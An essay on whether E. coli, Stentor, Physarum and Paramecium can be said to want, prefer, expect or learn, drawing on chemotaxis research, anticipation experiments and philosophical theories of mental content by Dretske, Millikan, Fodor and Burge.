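*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn counterclockwise, the filaments push the cell forward in a roughly straight line, which biologists call a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. A run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells in 1972. One of their plots, reproduced in the Collège de France's *Chemotaxis 1*, shows a normal cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average of 21 micrometres per second. A mutant that couldn't respond to chemicals made a single run that lasted all 7.2 seconds of its recording.

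The cell can't steer toward food and can change only how soon it tumbles. According to *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, the cell tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising and more often while it is falling, so runs toward the attractant last longer. Suppose a cell can swim only directly toward or away from food, at 20 micrometres per second. Runs toward the food last 1.3 seconds on average, runs away last 1 second, and each ends in a tumble of 0.1 seconds. One run in each direction, including the tumbles, takes 2.5 seconds and leaves the cell 6 micrometres closer to the food. At that rate, it gets a millimetre closer in about seven minutes.

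The cell detects a rise by comparing the present with the recent past. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly mixed the cells into a solution with more attractant, spread evenly. No direction was better than any other, but the cells stopped tumbling and swam straight for a while, as they do when approaching food.

According to *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015), a cell has more than 10,000 chemical receptors, mostly clustered at one end. They control a protein called CheA, which adds phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a second protein, CheY. CheY with a phosphate group attached diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. According to *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, an attractant that binds to the receptors slows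 CheA down, and a repellent speeds it up. When there is more attractant, less CheY carries a phosphate group, so the cell runs for longer before it tumbles.

### A memory of a few seconds

If nothing else happened, a cell in a rich broth would almost stop tumbling and swim straight out again. Small chemical tags called methyl groups prevent this. An enzyme called CheR attaches them to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them.

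Let *a* be the activity of CheA, *m* the amount of methylation and *l* the level of attractant, each measured from its starting level. *Maxwell's demon in biochemical signal transduction with feedback loop* uses a model in which, leaving out random noise, activity quickly settles at

*a* = *αm* − *βl*

where *α* and *β* are the strengths of the two effects. Methylation changes more slowly, and in the direction that cancels the change in activity:

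d*m*/d*t* = −*a*/*τ*

A larger *τ* makes the correction slower. Adding up the changes over time gives

*m*(*t*) = *m*(0) − (1/*τ*) ∫ *a* d*t*

Engineers call this integral feedback, because the correction depends on the running total (the integral) of past errors. Methylation stops changing only when *a* is back to zero, so activity returns to its starting level whatever the new attractant level.

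Suppose *α* and *β* are 1, *τ* is 3 seconds, and the attractant suddenly rises from 0 to 1. Activity falls at once to −1, then recovers along the curve −e^(−*t*/3). After 20 seconds, someone removes the attractant.

| Time | Attractant | Methylation | CheA activity | Tumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | Normal |
| Just after the rise | 1 | 0 | −1 | Rare |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 0.49 | −0.51 | Less than normal |
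| 4 seconds | 1 | 0.74 | −0.26 | Slightly less than normal |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | Normal |
| Just after the removal | 0 | 1.00 | +1 | Frequent |

The cell is in identical water in the first and last rows, but it behaves differently because its methylation still reflects the earlier concentration. Koshland thought this kind of retained information was as real and useful to a bacterium as memory is to people. It can last much longer than in the example. Lyon cites responses lasting from a few seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the receptor.

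In real cells the return to normal is precise because CheR works on inactive receptors and CheB on active ones. The speeds of both enzymes therefore depend on how active the receptors are, not on how much attractant is present, and they balance at only one level of activity, according to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* reports that the cell also responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as a rise from 10 to 11. The length of the memory is probably a compromise. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* finds that a cell has to average out random fluctuations to climb a gradient well, but if it averages over too long, it responds to directions it is no longer swimming in.

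This negative feedback, like a thermostat's, restores a normal level, but the level is that of CheA's activity, and with it the rate of tumbling. The feedback therefore doesn't show that the cell has food as its goal. A cell that has been in rich broth for a while tumbles about as often as one in poor broth, so nothing in this system corresponds to having had enough food. The cell moves toward food only because methylation lags behind changes in the attractant. If methylation kept up perfectly, CheA's activity would never change and the cell would wander at random.

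### Attraction without nutrition

In 1969 Julius Adler tested whether *E. coli* swims toward chemicals because they nourish it. He put a thin glass tube containing a chemical into a suspension of the bacteria and counted how many swam in. They entered tubes of fucose, a sugar that resembles galactose but that they couldn't use, and ignored some chemicals they could use, such as glycerol. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) lists his other evidence. Some mutants could still digest an attractant but no longer swam toward it. Chemicals with similar structures interfered with one another's attraction, as they would if they competed for the same receptors, while unrelated chemicals did not. Attractants still drew cells that already had something else to eat.

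Adler concluded that using a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction to it. The experiments show that nourishment from fucose can't be the reason a cell swims toward it, but they don't show that the cell wants nothing. A person who puts saccharin in her coffee gets no energy from it, but she may well want it because she wants something sweet. If the cell wants anything when it swims toward fucose, it wants something other than food.

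Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later found, however, that *E. coli* did swim toward glycerol, at concentrations similar to those Adler had used. The cells also swim toward oxygen and the nutrients proline and succinate, in ways that depend on their metabolism. Biologists call this energy taxis. The cell responds to a change in how much energy it is producing, and this change usually acts through CheA to affect how the cell swims.

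The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* relies mainly on energy taxis. It isn't attracted to chemicals that merely resemble its food. If researchers stop it from breaking down one attractant, it is no longer attracted to that chemical but is still attracted to the others. When it has another usable food, it stops swimming toward any of the attractants tested. These results are almost the opposite of Adler's, so "it is going where it can get energy" describes this bacterium much better than it describes *E. coli* swimming toward fucose.

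Egbert and colleagues used a computer model to show that a cell could swim toward food without sensors. The simulated cell's chance of tumbling rises with the concentration of a substance that its metabolism makes, so it travels when its metabolism is slow and tumbles roughly on the spot when it is well supplied. They offer the model as proof that this mechanism could work, not as evidence that any real bacterium uses it.

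Energy taxis is the closest thing in *E. coli* to a drive because it links movement to a bodily need. But it depends on what the cell is already taking in, whereas hunger can make a rat go to food before it has eaten any.

### Attractant against repellent

In 1974, Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent in the same tube. *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* reports that adding the attractant increased the number of cells that entered the tube despite the repellent. Adler and Tso concluded that the cells respond to whichever chemical is present at the more effective concentration, and they called this "decision-making".

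A similar conflict occurs in the gut. Human faeces contain the amino acid serine, which attracts many gut bacteria, and indole, a waste product that repels them and can stop them from growing. Some researchers had suggested that indole protects people from infection by driving harmful bacteria away. In *Navigating contradictions in enteric chemotactic stimuli* (2025), Franco, Gentry-Lear and colleagues tested this with *Salmonella* and pieces of pig colon. They soaked the tissue in different liquids for an hour, then exposed it to a mixture of normal bacteria and mutants that could swim but couldn't respond to chemicals.

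When the tissue had been soaked in plain buffer, the normal bacteria became five to ten times as successful as the mutants at colonising and invading it. Soaking the tissue in indole alone removed this advantage, but soaking it in indole plus serine, or in liquefied human faeces with the same concentration of indole, did not. Under the microscope, *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and several related species gathered around a source of faeces. In tests with known combinations of chemicals, indole reduced the attraction but did not turn it into repulsion.

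This is a graded trade-off between something good and something bad, the kind of evidence Shevlin considers most promising for desire. But a single type of receptor, Tsr, detects both serine and indole, which push its activity in opposite directions. Much of the "weighing" therefore happens at the receptor, before any signal reaches CheY. In the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, food odour and a dangerous barrier act on different neurons, and hunger changes the balance between them. Neither Adler and Tso nor Franco and colleagues tested whether a starved bacterium tolerates more repellent than a well-fed one, which would be a more informative experiment.

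### Glucose before lactose

In a broth of glucose and lactose, *E. coli* uses up the glucose, then usually pauses before it grows on the lactose. Jacques Monod described this pause in the 1940s. The cells need the time to make the proteins for using lactose.

Two mechanisms keep those proteins scarce while there is glucose. The genes for them stay off unless lactose gets into the cell, and a protein in the glucose transport system blocks lactose from entering while the cell is taking in glucose. Glucose also lowers the concentration of a small molecule that the cell needs to switch the genes on fully. When the glucose runs out, lactose enters, the small molecule builds up, and the cell starts to make the proteins.

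"*E. coli* prefers glucose" therefore accurately describes a pattern of choices, which makes sense because cells generally grow faster on glucose. It is much less clear that the cell has a preference in Spurrett's sense, an inner state that ranks the options and causes the choice. The blocking protein responds to the flow of glucose without comparing it with what lactose would provide. Some strains engineered to lack parts of the glucose system use glucose and other sugars at the same time. If the cells had a ranking of sugars separate from that system, we would expect at least some of the preference to survive.

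A defender could point out that natural selection probably favored cells with this pattern over cells without it, so the result of a comparison is built into the cell. That explains why the pattern evolved, but it doesn't show that the cell ranks anything now. An architect may put a lock on one door of an office building because she prefers that visitors use the other, but the building itself has no preference.

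### Does *E. coli* expect anything?

According to some theories, a creature must have beliefs to have desires, and a bacterium's best candidate for a belief is an expectation. *E. coli* becomes warmer when it enters a mammal's mouth and later runs short of oxygen in the gut. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie, 2008) examines whether the bacterium uses the warmth to prepare for the loss of oxygen.

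Researchers warmed cells from 25 °C to 37 °C while keeping plenty of oxygen in the water, and measured gene activity across the genome. The cells turned down genes for using oxygen and turned up genes for living with little of it. Across all the genes, the changes caused by warming correlated at 0.39 with those caused by removing oxygen. The changes caused by removing oxygen had almost no correlation with those caused by ultraviolet light, so this was not just a general response to stress. Removing oxygen also switched on genes that protect cells from heat.

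To test whether the two responses were connected for some unavoidable chemical reason, the researchers grew bacteria in conditions where oxygen rose 40 minutes after the temperature did, the opposite of what happens when bacteria enter a gut. In fewer than a hundred generations, the population's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions increased by more than 50%. Evolution could also undo the connection, since the correlation between the two responses sixteen minutes after warming was 0.53 in the original strain but only 0.19 in the evolved one.

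Tagkopoulos and colleagues call this "a true associative learning paradigm", but the learning happened in the lineage rather than in any one cell. A dog that learns that a bell means food changes during its own life. In this experiment, the change took many generations and probably happened because mutants with a weaker connection outgrew the rest. A cell of the original strain turns down its oxygen genes when warmed, even if neither it nor any recent ancestor has been inside an animal.

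That alone doesn't prove the individual cell expects nothing, because an animal could be born with an expectation. The case for expectation would be stronger if the cell could discover its mistake. After 44 minutes in warm, oxygen-rich water, the original cells' gene activity still resembled the low-oxygen pattern, though less than at 16 minutes. The cells might have been starting to correct the mistake, or a temporary response might have been fading. The experiment wasn't designed to tell these apart, and nothing in it suggests that a cell that has been wrong once responds differently the next time.

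In a second example, *E. coli* in the gut meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Lactose switches on the genes for using maltose before the maltose arrives, but maltose doesn't switch on the genes for using lactose. *Biological Prescience* distinguishes such anticipation from reactive processes, in which an organism senses a change and then responds. It argues that anticipation can be highly beneficial where the environment changes in reliable patterns. Lyon reports that when researchers grew the bacteria for 500 generations on lactose with no maltose afterward, the early response disappeared, though the cells could still use maltose.

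It is unclear how common such anticipation is. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, used the order in which seven nutrients occur along the gut to predict what *E. coli* should anticipate. The cells' gene activity matched 67% of these predictions, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing if each gene could only go up or down. In one clear failure, galactose turned the maltose genes down, although maltose usually comes later. Mutants made to turn these genes up instead were 12 to 20% less fit than normal cells, even when maltose arrived an hour after the galactose, so preparing early apparently did more harm than good.

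*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* looked for anticipation in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*, by comparing 203 pairs of conditions. Only two pairs showed a statistically significant sign of it. In the stronger case, cells growing on amino acids switched on genes that would help them grow on gelatin. The likely reason is that the bacterium can't distinguish amino acids from the short chains of them that gelatin provides, so even this case may not be anticipation.

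### What is a magnetic bacterium's state about?

Anyone who says that a bacterium wants or expects something also has to say what the relevant inner state is about. Fred Dretske raised this problem in 1986 with bacteria that contain chains of tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. Some of these bacteria live in the sea and die if they get too much oxygen. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points downward as well as north, so a bacterium that follows it swims down into mud with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can instead lead it up into water with enough oxygen to kill it.

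The bacterium has made a mistake if its magnets are supposed to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around the cell, since the bar magnet has changed that direction. Natural selection doesn't obviously favour either description, because in the past the magnets indicated low oxygen only by indicating the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports Dretske's observation that giving the bacterium another sense wouldn't settle the question. If it also used dim light to find deep water, its inner state could still be about "magnetic north or dim light".

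Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new signs of the same thing, its state can't be about a fixed list of signs instead of the thing itself. The bacterium can't learn new signs, so it has no state that is definitely about oxygen. But the requirement also seems to rule out mistakes by inborn senses. Dretske later apparently dropped it as a general condition, though he still thought that what a state is about can explain behaviour only through learning.

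Millikan instead looks at the part of the organism that uses the signal. The bacterium's swimming machinery helped its ancestors survive only when it took them to water with little oxygen. So for her the state is about such water, and a bacterium misled by the bar magnet is making a real mistake. Karen Neander's theory gives more weight to what a sensory system has the function of responding to, which favours saying that the state is about the magnetic field. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions to this general problem is convincing, and then offers its own.

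The biology makes the example less suitable than either side assumed. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, the cells line up with the field passively, as a compass needle does. A cell then has to search for the best level of oxygen only along a line, not in all three dimensions. If the field just turns the cell, the magnets may restrict the cell's path without giving its swimming machinery a signal to use. The bacteria also respond to oxygen itself. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes a bacterium from New England that swims south when there is a lot of oxygen, the opposite of what the usual account predicts. Biologists would have to find out how swimming south helps it before anyone could use Millikan's method to say what its state is about.

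When *E. coli* swims toward fucose, the case is like that of the bar magnet. On Millikan's approach, the cell's response is presumably about useful sugar, so the cell has made a mistake. On an approach like Neander's, the response is about whatever fits the receptor, so it hasn't.

### Burge's and Fodor's objections

Jerry Fodor and Tyler Burge think such states aren't representations at all, so we shouldn't ask what they are about. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), Fodor argues that a law of nature connects light with a single-celled organism's reaction to it, so we can explain the reaction without saying that the organism represents the light. If that connection were enough for representation, thermostats would have representations too. People also respond to properties that no such law connects with their senses, such as a painting's being a forgery. Nothing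 about the light from the painting guarantees that it is forged, so a buyer who turns it down for that reason must have represented it as a forgery, usually by inferring this from other evidence.

*E. coli* fits the first half of this argument well, because chemistry explains how aspartate changes its receptors and how the receptors change its swimming. One weakness of the argument is that it is often hard to say which properties appear in laws. Its standard may also be too strict, because an animal could represent a simple property such as distance.

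Burge gives a more specific test in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks representation begins with perception, and that perception requires constancies, which are ways of tracking one feature of the world while its effects on the senses vary. For example, a person can see that a plate is round even when it casts an oval image on the eye. An organism without constancies can still detect things, and its detectors can have biological functions. But a biologist can explain everything it does by those functions and what reaches its surface, so Burge thinks saying it also represents something adds no explanation.

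*E. coli* responds to a 10% rise in concentration in much the same way whether the concentration is high or low. This could be called a constancy, but the cell is responding to a change at its surface, not to a feature of the world beyond it. When Macnab and Koshland mixed *Salmonella* cells into a new solution, the cells responded as if they were swimming up a gradient. A constancy for gradients would have distinguished a rise caused by the cell's own swimming from one caused by mixing, so in that respect the experiment supports Burge.

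In *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, Schlicht (2018) proposes a compromise in which a whole organism can be directed at something without having an inner state that represents it, but only if the thing exists. On his view, being directed at something that doesn't exist requires representation. This fits *E. coli*, which can swim toward aspartate that is there but apparently can't look for aspartate in particular when there is none. A salmon, however, can still look for its home stream after the stream has dried up. If desires can be for things that don't exist, as most philosophers think, then being directed at something without representing it isn't enough for desire.

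### Applying the tests

Dickinson's test of whether an action depends on its outcome is easy to try on *E. coli*. Biologists often fix a cell to glass by one flagellum, so that the motor spins the cell's body instead of driving it through the water. When they add an attractant, the motor turns counterclockwise for longer, as it would in a free cell, even though the fixed cell can't swim anywhere. Like Hershberger's chicks, the cell responds the same way whether or not the response helps it reach food.

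The outcome-value test is less straightforward, because *A. brasilense* loses its attraction to a chemical when researchers stop it from breaking the chemical down. Similarly, the rats pressed a lever less after its pellets had made them ill, but they did so from memory, before they encountered the pellets again. The bacterium apparently responds only to the energy it is or isn't getting at the time, and *E. coli* swims toward fucose regardless of the energy it gets.

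*E. coli* shows some learning in a broad sense. In an experiment Lyon describes, cells spent 45 minutes short of phosphate and then an hour with plenty. When phosphate ran short again, they responded faster than cells that had not been through the first shortage, probably because they still had extra copies of the proteins that detect phosphate. That is a useful memory, but it isn't learning from reward, because the phosphate didn't return as a result of anything the cells did.

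Bacteria give a mixed result on Jonathan Bennett's unity condition. *E. coli* has about five types of receptor and responds to some 50 chemicals, which may have little in common except that they have been good or bad for bacteria. But they all work by changing when the cell tumbles, and we can replace "it wants food" with a list of the chemicals. The list also predicts better, because someone relying on "it wants food" would wrongly expect the cell to ignore fucose. But if a cell responds to its own energy production, as in energy taxis, we can predict that it will swim toward a usable food that no one has tested on it, which we couldn't do from a list. The cell still always gets there in the same way, though, whereas Bennett's food-seeking animal could run, swim, climb or dig.

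| Test | Result for *E. coli* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off (Shevlin) | Passes in part | Attractant and repellent both affect the response, but these experiments did not vary the cell's need |
| Ranking by expected value (Spurrett) | Undecided | Active CheY reflects whether things have been improving and affects when the cell turns, but this may not amount to giving each action a value |
| Reward learning (Schroeder, Arpaly, Dretske) | Fails on present evidence | A rise in attractant prolongs runs whatever the cell did to bring it about |
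| Outcome value (Dickinson) | Fails on present evidence | The cell has shown no memory of what a chemical was worth to it |
| Link between action and outcome (Dickinson) | Fails | A cell fixed to glass responds as if it could swim |
| Drive or desire (Butlin) | Undecided | The test needs a learned action that a new need could strengthen, and *E. coli* has shown none |
| Unity condition (Bennett) | Fails for most attractants; undecided for energy taxis | One way of moving covers every case, but energy taxis predicts responses to new foods |
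| Language (Davidson) | Fails | So do babies |

An experimenter could test for reward learning by raising the level of aspartate slightly each time a cell tumbled. An animal that learned from reward would start to tumble more. From what biologists know of the mechanism, *E. coli* should tumble less, because each rise suppresses the next tumble. If a cell did learn to tumble for aspartate, that would be strong evidence against this verdict.

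The best argument that *E. coli* already wants something comes from Millikan's theory, which doesn't require learning. A drop in active CheY has the function of keeping the cell on course for better conditions, so it is a state whose function is to bring about a certain result. Millikan calls simple signals that both report how things are and direct what to do about it "pushmi-pullyu representations", and Lyon applies the term to signals inside bacteria. On this view, the drop in CheY means something like "better this way, keep going". But the drop can't report without also directing, so the cell has no separate state that could stay the same while its information changed, whereas a person can still want coffee after learning that the café is closed.

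Lyon argues that much of what bacteria do is literally cognitive, and she has a good case if cognition means acquiring, storing and using information to survive. She compares broad, biological meanings of psychological words with narrow, human ones. In the broad sense, motivation is striving toward goals that are only implicit in what an organism needs to live, and *E. coli* plainly has that. The broad meaning of being directed at an object requires only the directedness, and she lists beliefs and desires under the human meaning.

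## Do other single cells choose and learn?

*E. coli* always gets to food the same way, by changing when it next tumbles. Many larger cells have more options. Amoebas crawl and engulf their prey. Ciliates, which have short beating hairs called cilia, can swim backwards, shrink, or let go of whatever they are holding. Biologists were already arguing at the start of the twentieth century about whether words like "desire" were needed to describe such behaviour.

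### Loeb and Jennings

The physiologist Jacques Loeb borrowed the idea of a tropism from botany to explain how many animals and algae move. Some plants turn their leaves until light falls on them evenly, and Loeb argued that light, a chemical or an electric current similarly forces an organism toward the source or away from it by acting more strongly on one side of its body. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes this view as influential when the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings published *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* in 1906. Jennings also wanted to explain behavior by mechanisms, but he expected to find simple versions of the ones that animals have, including learning. A tropism is an unlearned response to a stimulus, so Loeb's view has trouble explaining a cell that comes to respond differently to the same stimulus.

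Jennings wrote that if an amoeba were a large animal, people would at once credit it with pleasure, pain, hunger and desire, "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, quotes the sentence and thinks later research has strengthened the impression. But the sentence is about what people would say, which could mean either that we overlook the amoeba's desires because it is small or that watching a dog is weaker evidence of desire than we suppose. People also see pursuit and escape in a film of a white blood cell and a drifting bacterium. We have reasons beyond movement to credit a dog with desires, since it learns new ways to get food and can give up a trick that no longer works. Whether Jennings was right about the amoeba depends on whether single cells can do such things too.

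### Four ways to avoid an irritant

Jennings's best case was *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped ciliate visible to the naked eye. It glues itself to algal debris with mucus and draws food to its mouth by whirling the water. Jennings repeatedly squirted a red powder called carmine at it. At first the cell bent away. If the powder kept coming, it changed the beat of its cilia, which Science News compares to spitting out water. Next it contracted onto its anchor, and finally it let go and swam off. Jennings took care to show that the cell was not simply tired.

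In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce this sequence. *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena, 2019) explains that they had been unable to get *S. roeseli* and had used *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims much more readily. Their cells swam away soon after the powder arrived. The psychologists were also asking a different question, whether a cell would learn to treat a prod from a needle as a warning of the powder. Ciliate specialists nevertheless took the result as refuting Jennings.

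Dexter and colleagues obtained the right species from a pond at a golf club near Manchester. Carmine rarely affected these cells, so the researchers used tiny plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. They made 57 videos, some showing more than one cell. Few cells went through the whole sequence. Some contracted without bending first, and one contracted 20 times after a single squirt.

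The responses still followed an order on average. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 had bent or changed the beat of their cilia. In a separate count of cells that both contracted and made at least one of the milder responses, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases. If the order were random, we would expect about 22 cases, with a standard deviation of √44 / 2, or 3.3, so the result is 5.4 standard deviations above chance. This is strong evidence that Jennings was right about the order. The finding that all 44 detached cells had contracted first is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers compared it with a cell that contracts in only half of all trials, but nearly every cell they stimulated contracted at some point, whether or not it later detached.

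Dexter and colleagues describe the cell as "changing its mind" about how to respond. But azide may instead have built up with each squirt. A cell that bends at a low concentration, contracts at a higher one and detaches at an even higher one would go through the same sequence without changing its mind. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether a cell was reacting to the latest squirt or to the accumulated azide. Jennings used no azide, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but some effect of the powder inside the cell could have built up in the same way.

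The choice between contracting again and leaving looked like a coin toss. If a cell has the same chance *p* of detaching after every contraction, the share of cells still attached after *k* contractions is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The data fitted this formula closely, with *p* at 0.50. Of the 44 cells that eventually left, about 22 should therefore remain after one contraction, 11 after two and five or six after three. A cell that kept track of its failures would presumably be more likely to leave after the fifth contraction than after the first, but the data show no sign of this. The figures therefore suggest that the decision to leave, the most drastic in the sequence, involves no memory. It is still possible that each cell did become readier to leave, and that the change was hidden because some cells leave more readily than others.

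*S. roeseli* does better than *E. coli* on Jonathan Bennett's unity condition. Bending, reversing cilia, contracting and swimming off are quite different movements, and their obvious common feature is that each can reduce contact with an irritant. The explanation "It is trying to get away from the beads" covers all four. However, a list of the four responses and their usual order predicts the cell's behaviour just as well. Bennett's food-seeking animal would also dig if it had to, but nothing in these recordings suggests that *Stentor* would produce a fifth response.

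### A cell that balances its diet

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no nervous system and, for most purposes, no fixed shape. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with millions of nuclei, spread out as a network of tubes that can cover 900 square centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) explains how it moves. Every part of the cell contracts and relaxes rhythmically. Food makes the nearest part pulse faster and soften, so the fluid inside flows toward the food. Light and some salts make the cell stiffer, so less fluid flows toward them. Neighbouring parts synchronise their rhythms, so conditions at one end can affect the other.

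In 2010 Audrey Dussutour and colleagues offered *Physarum* eleven foods with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate, none of them ideal for it. The cell spread itself over several of the foods, so its combined intake came close to the ideal. For example, if the ideal were 70% protein and 30% carbohydrate, a cell could reach it by eating equal amounts of a food that is 90% protein and one that is 50% protein.

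No single food in the dish has the mix of protein and carbohydrate that *Physarum* ends up eating, so the cell can't reach that mix just by moving to the most attractive food. This behavior is closer to hunger for a particular nutrient than anything *E. coli* does. But the cell need not represent the ideal diet. If each part of it responded less to protein as protein built up in the shared fluid, and likewise for carbohydrate, the cell would settle at a certain mixture, much as a steam engine with a Watt governor settles at a certain speed.

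*Physarum* also accepts danger in return for food. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman let it choose between a rich food under strong light, which it normally avoids, and a poorer food in the dark. It chose the dark unless the lit food was at least five times as concentrated. In another experiment, the cell had to connect two foods with a tube that crossed from a dark area into a lit one. The tube bent so that more of its length lay in the dark, and bent further when the light was stronger.

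Reid calls this the optimum trade-off between a short path and exposure to light. He also points out that the tube has the same geometry as a ray of light passing between two materials, such as air and water. The ray takes the quickest path without weighing alternatives, so an optimum trade-off is poor evidence that anything inside the cell weighed the length of the path against the exposure to light.

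### When a third option changes the ranking

Latty and Beekman reported in 2011 that *Physarum*'s choices are not always consistent. The cells showed no preference between two options when one had the better food concentration and the other had the better light level. When the researchers added a third, inferior option, the cells' preference between the original two shifted.

Fixed values cannot produce this result. Suppose a cell gives options A and B a value of 5 each and chooses them equally often. Adding a third option, C, with a value of 2 does not change the values of A and B, so the cell should still choose them equally often. Economists usually call it irrational if the cell starts choosing A more often than B.

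*Physarum* may still have inner preferences even though its choices depend on which other options are available, because people's choices do too. A shop can sell more of an expensive coffee machine by displaying a worse one at a similar price, and the customers still want coffee. Consistent choices would not have shown that *Physarum* has preferences either. A device with one sensor for food and one for light could choose consistently by giving every option a fixed score, and it would be simpler than *Physarum*.

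If anything, the shift suggests that *Physarum* compares its options in some way, since three independent attractions would not affect one another. But the comparison may just be a physical effect of the cell's limited fluid, because a third destination could change how much reaches the other two.

To show that *Physarum* has a preference in Spurrett's sense, biologists would have to find the inner ranking behind its choices. Ray and colleagues looked for something like this by stretching a single strand of the cell between two foods and measuring its pulses at 50 points. According to Reid, about four times as much information passed between regions of the strand when one food was five times better than the other. The researchers said their method could not show that the pulses caused the decision. It is also unclear what counts as the decision, because *Physarum* chooses a food by flowing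 toward it. If the pulses are part of that flow, they are the choice itself and not a preference that explains it.

Experiments on repeated choices have a similar problem. Reid and others placed *Physarum* between two strips of agar with different amounts of food along them and compared its behaviour with ten possible rules. Its behaviour best matched a rule in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of food sites the cell has already found there. This rule performs almost as well as the mathematically best strategy. But the cell could follow it without any record of past rewards if the food it found drew more of its body into that strip.

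### Getting used to a stimulus

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* notes that an experimenter needs only one stimulus to study it. The main difficulty is ruling out fatigue and dulled senses. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* gives the usual test, which is to present something new or unpleasant. This quickly restores a habituated response, whereas a tired animal needs time to recover.

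In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Dussutour made *Physarum* reach food by crossing an agar bridge that contained quinine, which is bitter to people and repels the slime mould. Over five days the cells gradually stopped avoiding the quinine. Cells used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so general fatigue cannot explain the change.

The cells had apparently become used to quinine without learning that crossing a bridge led to food. Every bridge led to food, so if they had learned this, they should have crossed the caffeine bridge more readily too, but they did not.

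Quanta Magazine (2018) quotes the view that this is learning by the classical definition of habituation. The mechanism may be very simple. A later study found that *Physarum* absorbs the salt that repels it, which then circulates through the cell as a kind of memory. A year later, Smith-Ferguson and colleagues found the opposite effect. Cells repeatedly exposed to salt became more likely to avoid it, and they suggested this was because more salt had built up in the cells. If the memory is stored salt, it can make the cell either more or less tolerant, depending on the amount.

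*Stentor coeruleus*, the species that misled Reynierse and Walsh, contracts when someone taps its dish and gradually stops responding if the taps continue, which is called habituation. Drugs that block the production of new proteins tend to interfere with learning in animals, but Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, found that two such drugs made *Stentor* habituate faster. Gadye's *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* explains that the cell seems to store the memory by tagging proteins it already has. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) compares this machinery to that of human neurons. The similarity is interesting for the history of learning, but it is not evidence that *Stentor* can want anything.

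### Learning that one thing predicts another

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog that had repeatedly heard a bell before it got food began to salivate at the bell alone. This is associative learning, because the dog had learned how two events are related. A cell that could learn this way would be closer to desire than one that only habituates, because it would be responding to something that isn't there yet.

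The psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to show that the ciliate *Paramecium aurelia* can learn. In experiments she published in 1952, she repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of paramecia, coating it on every third dip with the bacteria they eat. When she then tested them with a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. A group that had been exposed only to a clean wire showed no such increase.

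Donald Jensen objected that Gelber had changed the water, not the cells. Some bacteria would have come off the wire, and paramecia gather where there are bacteria. He found large numbers of them near the wire after training. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before a final test.

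Gershman and colleagues argue that the stirring result is compatible with learning. Stirring spreads the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts food, and animals also stop responding to a signal that becomes uninformative. They quote another psychologist as saying that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze right after being shaken. They conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian learning.

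That seems too generous. An animal normally has to learn from experience that a signal has stopped being informative, but Katz and Deterline's paramecia changed their behavior after a single stir, as we would expect if leftover food had been attracting them. On the other hand, Gelber found that trained paramecia did not approach the wire in the dark, and leftover bacteria should have attracted them with or without light. But it is not obvious how a cell without eyes could find a thin wire by light, so Gelber's findings don't settle the question.

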